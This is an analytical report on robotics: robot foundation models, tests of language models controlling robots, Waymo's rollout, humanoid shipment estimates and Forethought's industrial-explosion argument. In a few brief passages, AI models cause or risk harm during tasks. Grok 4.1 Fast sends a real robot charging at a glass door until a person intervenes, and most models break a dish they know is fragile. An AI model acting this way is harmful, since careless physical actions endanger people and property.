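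Once the robot is working, the model takes in an instruction and the current camera image and produces a short run of movements. The robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with a new image. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. RT-2's largest version was much slower, producing only one to three commands a second while running on four AI chips outside the robot.

Developers have since made VLAs smaller so that they run faster. π0 has 3.3 billion weights, and the largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion, whereas Understanding Robots cites estimates in the trillions for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Small models react quickly but are worse at long plans and unfamiliar situations.

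Companies also disagree about what a robot's training should start from. 1X starts with a model that generates video and derives the robot's movements from it. Skild AI relies on simulations of many different robot bodies. They all expect broad training to produce better robots than training from scratch for each task, and there is good evidence that it does. The Toyota Research Institute compared an adapted general model with models each trained on a single task, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The general model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

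The amount of public robot training data is growing quickly from a tiny base. Ai2, the non-profit laboratory that makes MolmoAct, trained the first version of the model on 22 hours of its own recordings, about 10,600 clips averaging seven or eight seconds each. It released more than 720 hours of recordings with the second version.

### Newer models and the evidence for them

In August 2026, Skild AI and Generalist showed models that they said could learn a task from a single human demonstration. Generalist's model, GEN-1.5, also seemed to show some physical common sense. When asked to put a block into a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, it removed the paper first, although nobody had told it to. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that the company was seeing real generalisation from its physical data. He had worried that the generalisation came only from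 the language model inside the system.

If one demonstration can reliably replace 130, robots will need far less preparation for each new job. But both companies chose what to show, and neither showed a failure rate across many homes or workplaces. Moving a block is also easier than most paid work.

Larger models may also help. Import AI's *The bitter lesson for robotics* (2026) attributes progress at the home-robot company Sunday to training "a really big model". The "bitter lesson" is the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat special-purpose designs. But a robot's onboard computer limits how large its model can be.

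Robots do housework much less well than the videos suggest. Stanford's AI Index found that robots failed roughly 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). That rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and it is compatible with Physical Intelligence's 52% because that company collected new demonstrations before its tests. Buyers should probably expect a failure rate closer to 88% in a home that is new to the robot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early.

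Many of the demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed need some qualification.

| Demonstration | What the company showed or claimed | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoid sorts packages | 95% accuracy | The company's own figure, but the video is a full hour without cuts |
| CATL's humanoids plug connectors into battery packs | 99% reliability at human speed | The company's own figures |
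| Skild AI's robot puts earphones in their case | Success, with corrections on the way | The video runs at varying speeds, so viewers can't easily time the robot |
| Physical Intelligence's robot tidies bedrooms | Success in homes outside its training data | The company's own claim, and videos of this task often run up to ten times too fast |
| Loki Robotics' cleaner works in offices and on campuses | Eight-hour shifts for over six months | People took over remotely in many unusual situations |
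| Tesla's Optimus drops a bag into an outdoor bin | Success | It happened in Tesla's training warehouse, and the robot didn't have to walk there |
| 1X's Neo waters plants | Success | The robot doesn't appear to have acted on its own |

Only the last demonstration seems to have involved no autonomy. Figure's uncut, hour-long video is stronger evidence than a polished clip of a harder task, because it shows the robot struggling and recovering.

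Independent tests would settle many of these doubts, but they are expensive. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that a tester needs either a large simulation or real robots, and that somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. One solution is to have volunteers compare two models at a time and combine the results into a ranking, as in a chess tournament. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this because it takes fewer trials. But some teams that volunteered for RoboArena, a ranking of this kind, often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which could distort the results.

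### Language models at the controls

General language models can also help robots deal with unfamiliar situations. They have broad knowledge, and developers can improve them without collecting robot data. Google tried this in 2022 with SayCan, which used a language model to divide a job like cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag. Other software then had to move the robot, which turned out to be harder than planning the steps.

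Even the planning was weak until recently. In late 2025, the company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner that had to find a packet of butter in an office and deliver it to the right person, a task that required no dexterity. Tom's Hardware's *Stressed-out AI-powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown* reports that the best model succeeded 40% of the time, while people averaged 95%.

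Anthropic's July 2026 study is the most detailed test of how the method of control affects the result. Berman and colleagues tested twelve models on a range of robots, including a simulated humanoid, a four-legged machine and an arm. The models could command the joints or gripper directly, write a program to do so, train a small neural network by trial and error, or supervise an already trained controller.

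The models rarely succeeded at direct control. Each model tried LIBERO's 40 standard tasks five times, and success rates ranged from zero to 5.5%. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of its 200 attempts. Newer models often reached or touched the right object before failing. Much of the difficulty was in judging where things were. Every model improved greatly when given a cursor it could move over the camera image to read the distance to an object, and Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% on a smaller set of ten tasks.

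The researchers also let the language models supervise MolmoAct. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. All the language models did far better this way than on their own, but worse than MolmoAct did unsupervised, because they intervened when they shouldn't have. On the three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete, several language models had some success, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant portion of its attempts. Each model had only 36 attempts at these tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the results still suggest that the two kinds of model fail at different things.

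The models were also too slow to control walking robots in real time. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every two and a half to five seconds, so they would have to become 200 to 400 times faster. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while each model computed its next command, but even then, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

Some models did better by writing a program that ran without them, and the best programs kept the simulated four-legged robot balanced for the whole test, which lasted nearly two seconds. When the models directed a real four-legged robot with a ready-made walking controller, none completed a lap of an office corridor. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging at a glass door that reflected its target, until someone stopped the robot.

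The CaP-X project tested more than 12 leading models on over 100 handling tasks by having them write code to control a robot. The best models succeeded over 30% of the time without any training for the tasks, but were 56 percentage points behind people. Results depended strongly on which commands the code could use. All the models did better with a ready-made command for picking up an object than with separate commands for each step.

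CaP-X then built the models into an agent that could make repeated attempts and combine several candidate programs. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that this agent equalled or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks using only the basic functions. The agent averaged 18% on the altered LIBERO tasks, where π0.5 averaged 13%. An 18% average is too low for any practical use, but the agent had no training on those tasks.

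The project also used reinforcement learning to train a small coding model, whose success rate in simulation rose from 20% to 72% after 50 rounds. A real arm running its programs lifted a cube in 84% of attempts and stacked cubes in 76%. Rigid cubes are unusually easy to simulate, so the same approach might not work as well for cloth or cables.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra came out about two months after Anthropic's study. Robocurve, which tests robots, had Astra direct a gripper to place a block in a bowl by specifying the gripper's exact positions. Astra succeeded 95% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded 5% of the time. Astra also briefly led a ranking called RoboDojo, ahead of specialised robot models such as π0.5. An OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and Understanding Robots considered the fifth attempt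 astonishingly good.

Robocurve's result deserves more weight than the painting because the company doesn't make the models it tests. However, the company began in 2026 and consists only of its two founders, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*. They had earlier found that Fable 5 sometimes outperformed an open robot model on simple tasks, so the model's 5% on the block task shows how much results can vary between tasks. Astra's 95% may also be a poor guide to its performance on other tasks.

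Later tests support this. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes one in which Astra had to use robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve added tools for adjusting the arms' speed and for sending several commands at once, Astra succeeded in all 10 and typically took four minutes. With only ten attempts of each kind, chance could explain part of the higher success rate, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gain in speed.

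The average cost of AI processing fell from $164.34 per attempt to $12.72. At four minutes an attempt, that is still about $190 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot. A specialised model is also much quicker at such tasks. In Robocurve's test with the block and the covered bowl, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 removed the paper and finished the job, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

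In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct it while a separate controller kept it balanced. They had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then faced new room layouts and lighting. The newest version of Astra, GPT-6.2, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. On a measure that gives credit for unfinished tasks, it scored 71 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the September version.

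The results repeated Rivière and Denain's pattern in an extreme form. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they knew it was fragile.

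### Do robots still need breakthroughs of their own?

Progress in chatbots probably tells us more about robots than many sceptics assume. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and Mythos Preview 0.389 on Anthropic's combined score for all the robot bodies except the walking robot with a ready-made controller. Anthropic has said that its models' progress in programming a robot dog came from general scaling, not from any special effort on robotics. The same may not be true of Astra, since OpenAI employs robotics staff, but Understanding Robots considers it almost certain that some of the tasks Astra solved weren't in its training data.

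Roboticists disagree about how far this will go. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton expects robots to keep a small model on board, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and an internet connection can fail. In *Robot-Use Agents*, MIT professor Isola (2026) emphasizes that a language model can use many different robots as tools without special tuning for each. He admits that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, but suspects that their slowness and unreliability can be overcome.

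The evidence so far favours combining language models with robot models. Language models are better at working out what to do in a new situation, while robot models are faster and more reliable at movements they have been trained on. Anthropic's trials with MolmoAct show that combining them isn't yet easy, because a supervising language model can spoil good movements as well as correct bad ones. But this looks like an ordinary engineering problem, and newer models already handle it better. Language models can also help indirectly, by writing simulations and producing training data for the smaller robot models.

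General AI has helped much less with robots' grip. In the November test, better models raised the total score but still got no laundry into the machine, possibly in part because of the simulated hands. A sceptic can therefore still argue that robots need better hands, or much more practice using them. It is harder to argue that they also need a separate breakthrough in planning or common sense, because they can increasingly get both from language models.

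## How fast could capable robots spread?

Self-driving cars are the best precedent for the spread of capable robots, because they already work among the public and their history is long enough to measure. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg's estimates, listed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026. So Waymo took eleven years to go from starting the project to serving the public in one city, and six more to reach a few thousand cars.

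The last few per cent of reliability caused much of the delay. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) revisits 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

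Waymo has grown quickly since the technology began to work. Brooks quotes an August 2025 estimate that totals about 1,840 cars in five cities, and the fleet roughly doubled over the next year, to about 3,600. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo tripled its annual rides to 15 million in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by late October 2026. Even if the fleet kept doubling every year, it would take about eight years to reach a million cars (3,600 × 2⁸ ≈ 920,000).

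Figures from California suggest that Waymo's ridership may not keep doubling. According to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September 2026. That was 50% more than a year earlier, but the weekly rate was only about 8% above April's. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and ridership fell over the summer. But its fleet kept growing, and its cars drove 47.9% of their third-quarter miles without a passenger.

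Waymo is nonetheless expanding. In late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles of service in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It can afford to expand faster than demand because it raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, calculates that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, although part of that loss comes from other projects. Few robot makers could sustain losses on this scale for so long.

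Driverless taxis also still depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but at some of them they first requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as shutting doors that passengers leave open. The cars stop for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles, according to Hubbard's figures. That is much less often than every few miles, a belief that Brooks mentions. If Hubbard's figures are right, one remote worker can look after many cars, and the need for human help probably reduces Waymo's profits more than it slows its growth.

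### The cost of keeping a robot running

Starship's delivery robots, Lee's example of slow deployment, have a simpler task than Waymo's cars. They are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, and Lee doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He guesses that the company grew slowly because engineers had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, people still had to maintain them, and delivering lunches didn't earn much. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts at least three people in every delivery of this kind: someone who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who stands by in case of trouble.

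Repairs would be a bigger problem for a humanoid with dozens of joints. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If a $30,000 robot works 20 hours a day for three years, its purchase price comes to about $1.40 per hour of work. A $1,000 repair every week would add about $7 an hour, five times as much as the robot itself. If the robot also works at a third of human speed, as many do, matching an hour of human work would cost about $25.

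Robots can be durable. Brooks reports that a Sawyer, a factory robot made by one of his former companies, had run for 35,236 hours when it was shut down in late 2025, though it had no legs. Lee expects businesses to prefer such simple machines for most jobs. A robot bolted to the floor may do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, and the employer can hire someone to bring it the parts. Automation could spread widely even if humanoids sold badly, though people would still have work to do beside the machines.

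### Brooks's predictions, scored

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them every year since. The table shows some of his predictions about cars, robots and AI.

| Prediction | Date he gave | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 or later | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 | Too pessimistic by eight years |
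| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 or later | Waymo was in 15 cities | Very probably right |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 or later | They made up less than 8.5% in 2025 | Right, but he calls himself "way too optimistic" |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | 2028 or later | Brooks knew of no solid demonstration of even one task | Very probably right |
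| A laboratory robot carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 or later | Brooks knew of no plausible demonstration | Right, but too optimistic |
| A conversational AI with long-term context on the market | 2025 | By his account, AI still lacked a suitable memory | Too optimistic |
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models took off in 2023 | Right |

This is a good record, but it is weaker evidence for the slow case than it looks. Most of the predictions are that something will happen no earlier than a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the thing happens before that year, so it counts as correct even if the thing never happens. The record therefore shows that Brooks is good at spotting exaggerated promises, but not that he can predict when a technology will arrive.

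Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a robot technology arriving earlier than Brooks predicted. A Waymo passenger can ride across San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, which is most of what he didn't expect until 2032. He gives Waymo only partial credit because people help its cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. He also wrote in January that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real taxi service. By October, Tesla's service area in Houston covered about 250 square miles, according to Lambert, although that doesn't show how many of its cars ran without a supervisor.

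Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of 2026 and argued that it would then have to quintuple in a year to prove him wrong about the 50 cities. It had already reached 15 by October, so it would only have to grow a little more than threefold, though that still seems unlikely in one year. The speed of SpaceX's expansion surprised him too. The total number of Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very high for any complex technology.

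His newer predictions are about humanoids. He expects the dexterity of robots on the market to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless someone invents new mechanical systems for them. He quotes a robot company's chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030. That would be roughly 13 million robots, far more than in any industry forecast.

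### How many humanoids are there?

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies sell. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 for 2025 under a narrow definition, while the bank UBS put the number at about 18,600. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

| Who counted | First half of 2026 | Agibot | Unitree | All other makers, by subtraction |
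|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | About 5,300 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 | About 11,400 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers | | | |
| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 from China | | | |

The first three are research firms. Their figures come from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The other two are Chinese industry bodies. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the Alliance's figure alongside the Western ones. The highest count appears in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid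 robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times.

The research firms roughly agree about the two largest makers, Agibot and Unitree, with estimates of their combined sales ranging from 13,600 to 16,700 robots. They disagree far more about smaller makers. IDC counts more than twice as many robots from them as Counterpoint does, and the Committee of 100's total implies at least 23,000. This suggests that the counts differ mainly because they include different machines. One firm may count a child-sized robot, or one with arms and a head on a wheeled base, while another leaves it out. Small private companies' sales are also hard to check, and an industry body has an interest in reporting a large number.

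Reports differ on what China's 78% share of humanoid robots measures. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives 77.9% as the share that China shipped. According to Koetsier, Chinese customers bought about 78% of the robots, but Chinese companies made 95% of them.

The research firms also disagree about who uses the robots. IDC says about 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. Both could be right if one firm counts a robot that dances in a shopping centre as an exhibit and the other counts it as commercial. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment, research and data collection over the next five years, which supports IDC's picture because it implies that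 they haven't yet.

By IDC's figures, about 7,700 robots went to other customers, including factories, shops and warehouses, in six months. That is real growth, but many of those robots are probably still being tried out. Sales also aren't evidence that the robots work well, since a university may buy one precisely because it doesn't yet.

### Extending the trend

Makers have to multiply their shipments by about 54 to get from 18,600 robots a year to a million. How long this takes depends almost entirely on how fast shipments grow.

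| Shipments each year grow by a factor of | Years to reach a million a year | Starting from 2025 | A comparable growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 2028 | Humanoids in the first half of 2026, which grew roughly four- to fivefold |
| 2 | 5.7 | 2031 | The research firms' forecasts for 2030 |
| 1.38 | 12.4 | 2037 or 2038 | Falcon 9 launches |

The years in the second column come from dividing the logarithm of 54 by the logarithm of the growth factor. Annual doubling gives about 595,000 robots in 2030. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million for that year and IDC more than 750,000, so both expect growth to slow a great deal.

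A million a year would still be few compared with the number of people who do physical work. Lee estimates that it will take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to mass use, by which he has in mind 100 million to a billion robots. If shipments doubled every year from 2025, makers would build their 100 millionth robot during 2037. Even the early end of Lee's estimate would require growth almost that fast.

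The trend could break, most likely because robot makers run out of laboratories, schools and showrooms to sell to before their robots are good enough for paid work. Growth would then stall until the AI improved, however many robots the factories could make. Politics is another risk when one country makes nearly all the robots. Linda Sui, the founder of Smart Analytics Global, warns that regulation and geopolitical tension could affect the next phase of growth.

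Safety rules are also a problem for robots that balance. Industrial robots must have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but a walking robot may fall on someone when its power goes off. Brooks's factory robots had a circuit to deal with a similar problem, which made the arms brake themselves when the power failed. He thinks someone may find an equivalent for legs, but nobody has yet.

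### The case for a sudden change

People who expect robots to spread fast argue that AI will soon remove the main reason robots aren't useful. They don't usually rely on shipment figures.

Jang thinks robots are at the start of the same steady, rapid improvement as language models, perhaps compressed into 12 to 24 months. He argues that more companies are working on the right problems and that they can reuse much of the same training data on different robots. In April 2026 he predicted that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027, followed quickly by a dozen or more from American and Chinese companies.

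Jang expects only a few thousand enthusiasts to buy these robots in the first year, when they might tidy things away, fold laundry and do some party tricks. He thinks homes will get them first because homeowners will put up with an interesting robot that isn't very useful. Once the robots become very useful, he expects "explosive adoption" in businesses and factories. Brooks could accept the forecast for the first year. He doubts that anyone will sell a robot before 2030 that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, but a robot can fold laundry in one room without being able to do that. Jang expects useful robots to become disruptive soon afterwards, but Brooks thinks that problems with hands and safety will hold robots back for at least a decade.

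Cotra's argument begins with AI research. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a sector's output if all the people stopped working. In every major sector today, it would fall to zero. Farmers have excellent machines, but the machines would sit idle without them. She defines three thresholds for moving beyond this dependence on people.

Imagine a robot factory in which people and AI together make 100 robots a week.

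| Threshold | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines can produce something without people, however slowly | Without people, the factory makes 3 robots a week |
| Parity | Losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people | It makes 60 without people and 40 without AI |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left | It makes 110 without people |

Chess has passed the third threshold, because a human partner can no longer improve a chess program's moves. Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which she defines as everything from chip factories to power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years and wouldn't be very surprised if it already had. Parity might follow a couple of years later. Companies would then have the equivalent of millions of AI researchers instead of thousands of human ones,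 and she expects supremacy within another year.

She thinks the AI that came out of this process would need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including how to control robots, mine ore and make chips. Automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

This is the weakest step in the argument for a rapid spread, because building and deploying machines is what has taken Waymo so long. Better AI would remove some causes of that delay. A car that needed no remote help and learned each new city immediately would be cheaper to run and easier to introduce. But Waymo would still have to build the cars, find customers and get permission to operate. Cotra's argument about the order of events is stronger, because robots that learn a job from a few examples would also solve much of the data problem that makes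 them so expensive to adapt now.

### Putting people under AI direction

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes what might happen once AI can do the thinking. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robots build more robots, which build still more. Forethought calls its analysis a rough note and expects three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Next, robots take over the physical work. Finally, extremely small machines build things at the scale of atoms.

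The first stage is the AI-directed human labour that Cotra and Lee discuss. Besides instructing each worker, the AI would reorganise the factory around what it learned and coordinate many people on one project. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The second comes from comparing top firms with average ones. The third is based on the assumption that many office workers move to manual work when AI takes over their jobs.

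Multiplying these factors probably exaggerates the gain. Top firms may produce three times as much partly because they have better machines or better staff, and an AI giving advice through an earpiece can't supply the machines. Output also grows more slowly than the number of workers if they have to share the same equipment. In a standard economic model in which labour accounts for half of production, four times as much effective labour doubles output (4^½ = 2). With Forethought's full threefold gain from better organisation, the total is sixfold rather than twelvefold. If each of Forethought's three factors were 1.5, multiplying them would give only 3.4.

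Even a threefold gain would be enormous. But Forethought bases its estimate on differences between existing workers and firms, not on a trial of AI directing workers. People may also refuse to work this way, and Lee hopes they would.

### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, growth depends on how long it takes robots and their factories to double in number. The number of robots worldwide most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to direct it, a doubling might take about a year, although the appendix with the calculations ends with "a few years". Forethought calculates its estimate in two ways. Its page shows both formulas inverted, but the worked results mostly use the correct versions.

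The first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth:

doubling time = value of the physical capital ÷ value added per year

Forethought's example is American manufacturing in 2022, which it lists as having $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added. These figures must be in trillions, because manufacturing makes up about a tenth of an economy worth more than $25 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because both figures are off by the same factor. Dividing capital by value added gives 2.1 years. Forethought then assumes that AI would make the factories two to four times as productive, cutting the time to between six months and a year.

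The simple division ignores that new machines can help build more machines, which speeds up growth, and that old machines wear out, which slows it. If capital grows continuously at a rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 / *g* years. The table shows the doubling times for the same figures, assuming where stated that a tenth of the capital wears out each year.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time |
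|---|---|---|
| All value added becomes new capital, and nothing wears out | 48% | 1.4 years |
| As above, but a tenth of the capital wears out each year | 38% | 1.8 years |
| Only half of value added becomes new capital, with the same wear | 14% | 4.9 years |
| AI doubles production, and all of it becomes new capital, with the same wear | 86% | 0.8 years |
| AI doubles production, and half of it becomes new capital, with the same wear | 38% | 1.8 years |

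A doubling time of a year or less therefore requires both much more productive factories and an economy that uses nearly everything they make for further growth. But American factories also make food, medicines and clothes, which people will still want, and a biscuit factory can't easily switch to making motors.

The second method asks how long a robot would take to earn the cost of building another:

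doubling time = cost of a robot ÷ what it earns in a year

Forethought assumes that an American manual worker earns $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night would do three times as much work, and one that also matches the best workers would double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, a robot would earn enough to buy another in five months. At IDC's average price of just under $30,000, it would take about six weeks.

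These figures show why investors are interested, but today's $30,000 robot can't do $240,000 worth of work in a year. The wage would also fall as robots became common, because customers wouldn't pay $40,000 a year for labour that millions of machines could supply. Forethought lengthens the five-month estimate to between one and two years, because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. It then halves the result to allow for free AI labour.

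Forethought also expects growth to accelerate, because robots get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. It suggests that the number of robots will double one to five times before they become twice as easy to make, which would double the growth rate. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. In practice, growth would run into physical limits long before then. As a comparison for these limits, Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

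Recent prices give less reason to expect such rapid learning. Forethought's table includes an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that a robot's cost halves each time production doubles. IDC's figures show shipments rising 5.3-fold in a year, or 2.4 doublings, while the average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000. That is a fall of about 8% per doubling. If costs had halved with each doubling and prices had fallen at the same rate, the average robot would now sell for about $7,000. One year's prices can't settle the question, because the average also depends on which models people buy, and a proper estimate would count all the robots ever made.

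### Factories, materials, permits and experiments

Forethought lists several obstacles to robots spreading as fast as it estimates. The clearest is the time it takes to build factories. A new factory normally takes one to two years. If robots doubled every five months, companies would have to build new factories within weeks, about 50 times as fast, which would be very expensive. Forethought thinks the extra cost becomes small when a doubling takes about two years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled at about that rate.

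Companies could get around this for a while by converting existing factories to make robots, with people doing the work robots couldn't. That would speed up the first few doublings most. Once they ran out of suitable factories, they would need new buildings and, by then, many more motors, chips and power stations.

Materials could therefore limit growth even if robots became very good at assembly. Forethought leaves resource limits out of its basic estimate and expects energy, not raw materials, to ultimately limit the number of robots. It says that a single component whose cost falls slowly could hold back the rest of production if nobody found a substitute. Suppose robot factories doubled their capacity every year but the supply of one essential metal doubled only every six years. After six years, the factories would have the capacity to make 64 times as many robots but only enough metal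 for twice as many. Designers might use less of the metal, but they would have to cut the amount in each robot by about 97% for the factories to run at full capacity.

Automated factories could spread faster than robots in streets or homes because they face less regulation. Waymo needed California's approval in August before it could expand into 18 counties, while a company that uses robots inside its own fenced factory needs fewer permits. Governments might also speed up adoption for military reasons, as Forethought expects rival states to do.

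AI can run many physical experiments at once, but it can't speed up every one. To be reasonably confident that a robot succeeds 99.99% of the time, a company needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. With 100 robots that each take five minutes per attempt, it could finish in just over a day. But finding out whether a robot hand lasts 10,000 hours normally takes 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of continuous use. Testing 100 hands at once shows which ones fail early but doesn't make the others wear out sooner. Engineers can shorten such tests by overloading the parts, but they then need to know that the parts fail in the same way under normal use.

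For these reasons, an initial doubling time of two to five years seems easier to defend than one year, even if AI can already do all the thinking and control the robots well. Growing from a million capable robots to 100 million requires about 6.6 doublings. That would take about seven years if the number doubled every year, 13 years if it doubled every two years, and 33 years if it doubled every five.

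## How far can AI disrupt the economy while robots lag?

Americans earn nearly half of their wages in jobs they could do entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated this in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used surveys of what each occupation involves to rule out those clearly tied to a place, such as occupations that require daily work outdoors or operating vehicles. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of American jobs and 46% of wages, so on average they paid about 45% more than the others.

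Dingel and Neiman call 37% an upper bound because they ignored many job features that make working from home difficult but not impossible. When they judged each occupation themselves, they found that 32% of jobs, accounting for 42% of wages, could be done from home. The two methods agree about most kinds of work.

| Occupations | Can work from home (surveys) | Can work from home (own judgement) |
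|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100% | 100% |
| Education and libraries | 98% | 85% |
| Law | 97% | 84% |
| Management | 87% | 84% |
| Office and administrative support | 65% | 51% |
| Architecture and engineering | 61% | 88% |
| Sales | 28% | 21% |
| Doctors, nurses and medical technicians | 5% | 6% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 1% | 0% |
| Construction | 0% | 0% |

Whether a job can be done from home is only a rough guide to whether it needs a body. Nearly all teachers are counted as able to work from home, since so many taught by video in 2020, and leaving them out would lower the total share of such jobs by about six percentage points. But *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites research showing that pupils in American districts that taught remotely did significantly worse. Kording and Marinescu therefore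 class teaching as physical work, along with surgery and arguing a case in court.

Many jobs also mix desk work with physical work. Suppose a plumber spends one day a week on quotes and invoices. An AI that took over the paperwork would leave five days for repairs instead of four, so the plumber could do a quarter more of them. Counting whole jobs misses this effect. Dingel and Neiman cite a finding that the median worker could do only 6% of their job from home, but that figure misses some desk work too. A nurse has to be on the ward, for example, but a computer could write up the nurse's notes.

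A smaller share of jobs can be done remotely in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman put the share below 25% in Mexico and Turkey and above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. If AI can do desk work long before robots can do the rest, rich countries will probably feel the effects first.

### When only desk work becomes cheap

An AI could draw up a thousand plans for a house extension in an afternoon, but the owner needs only one, and someone still has to lay the bricks. Economists describe such bottlenecks with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from its inputs. A common one for desk work *C* and physical work *P* is:

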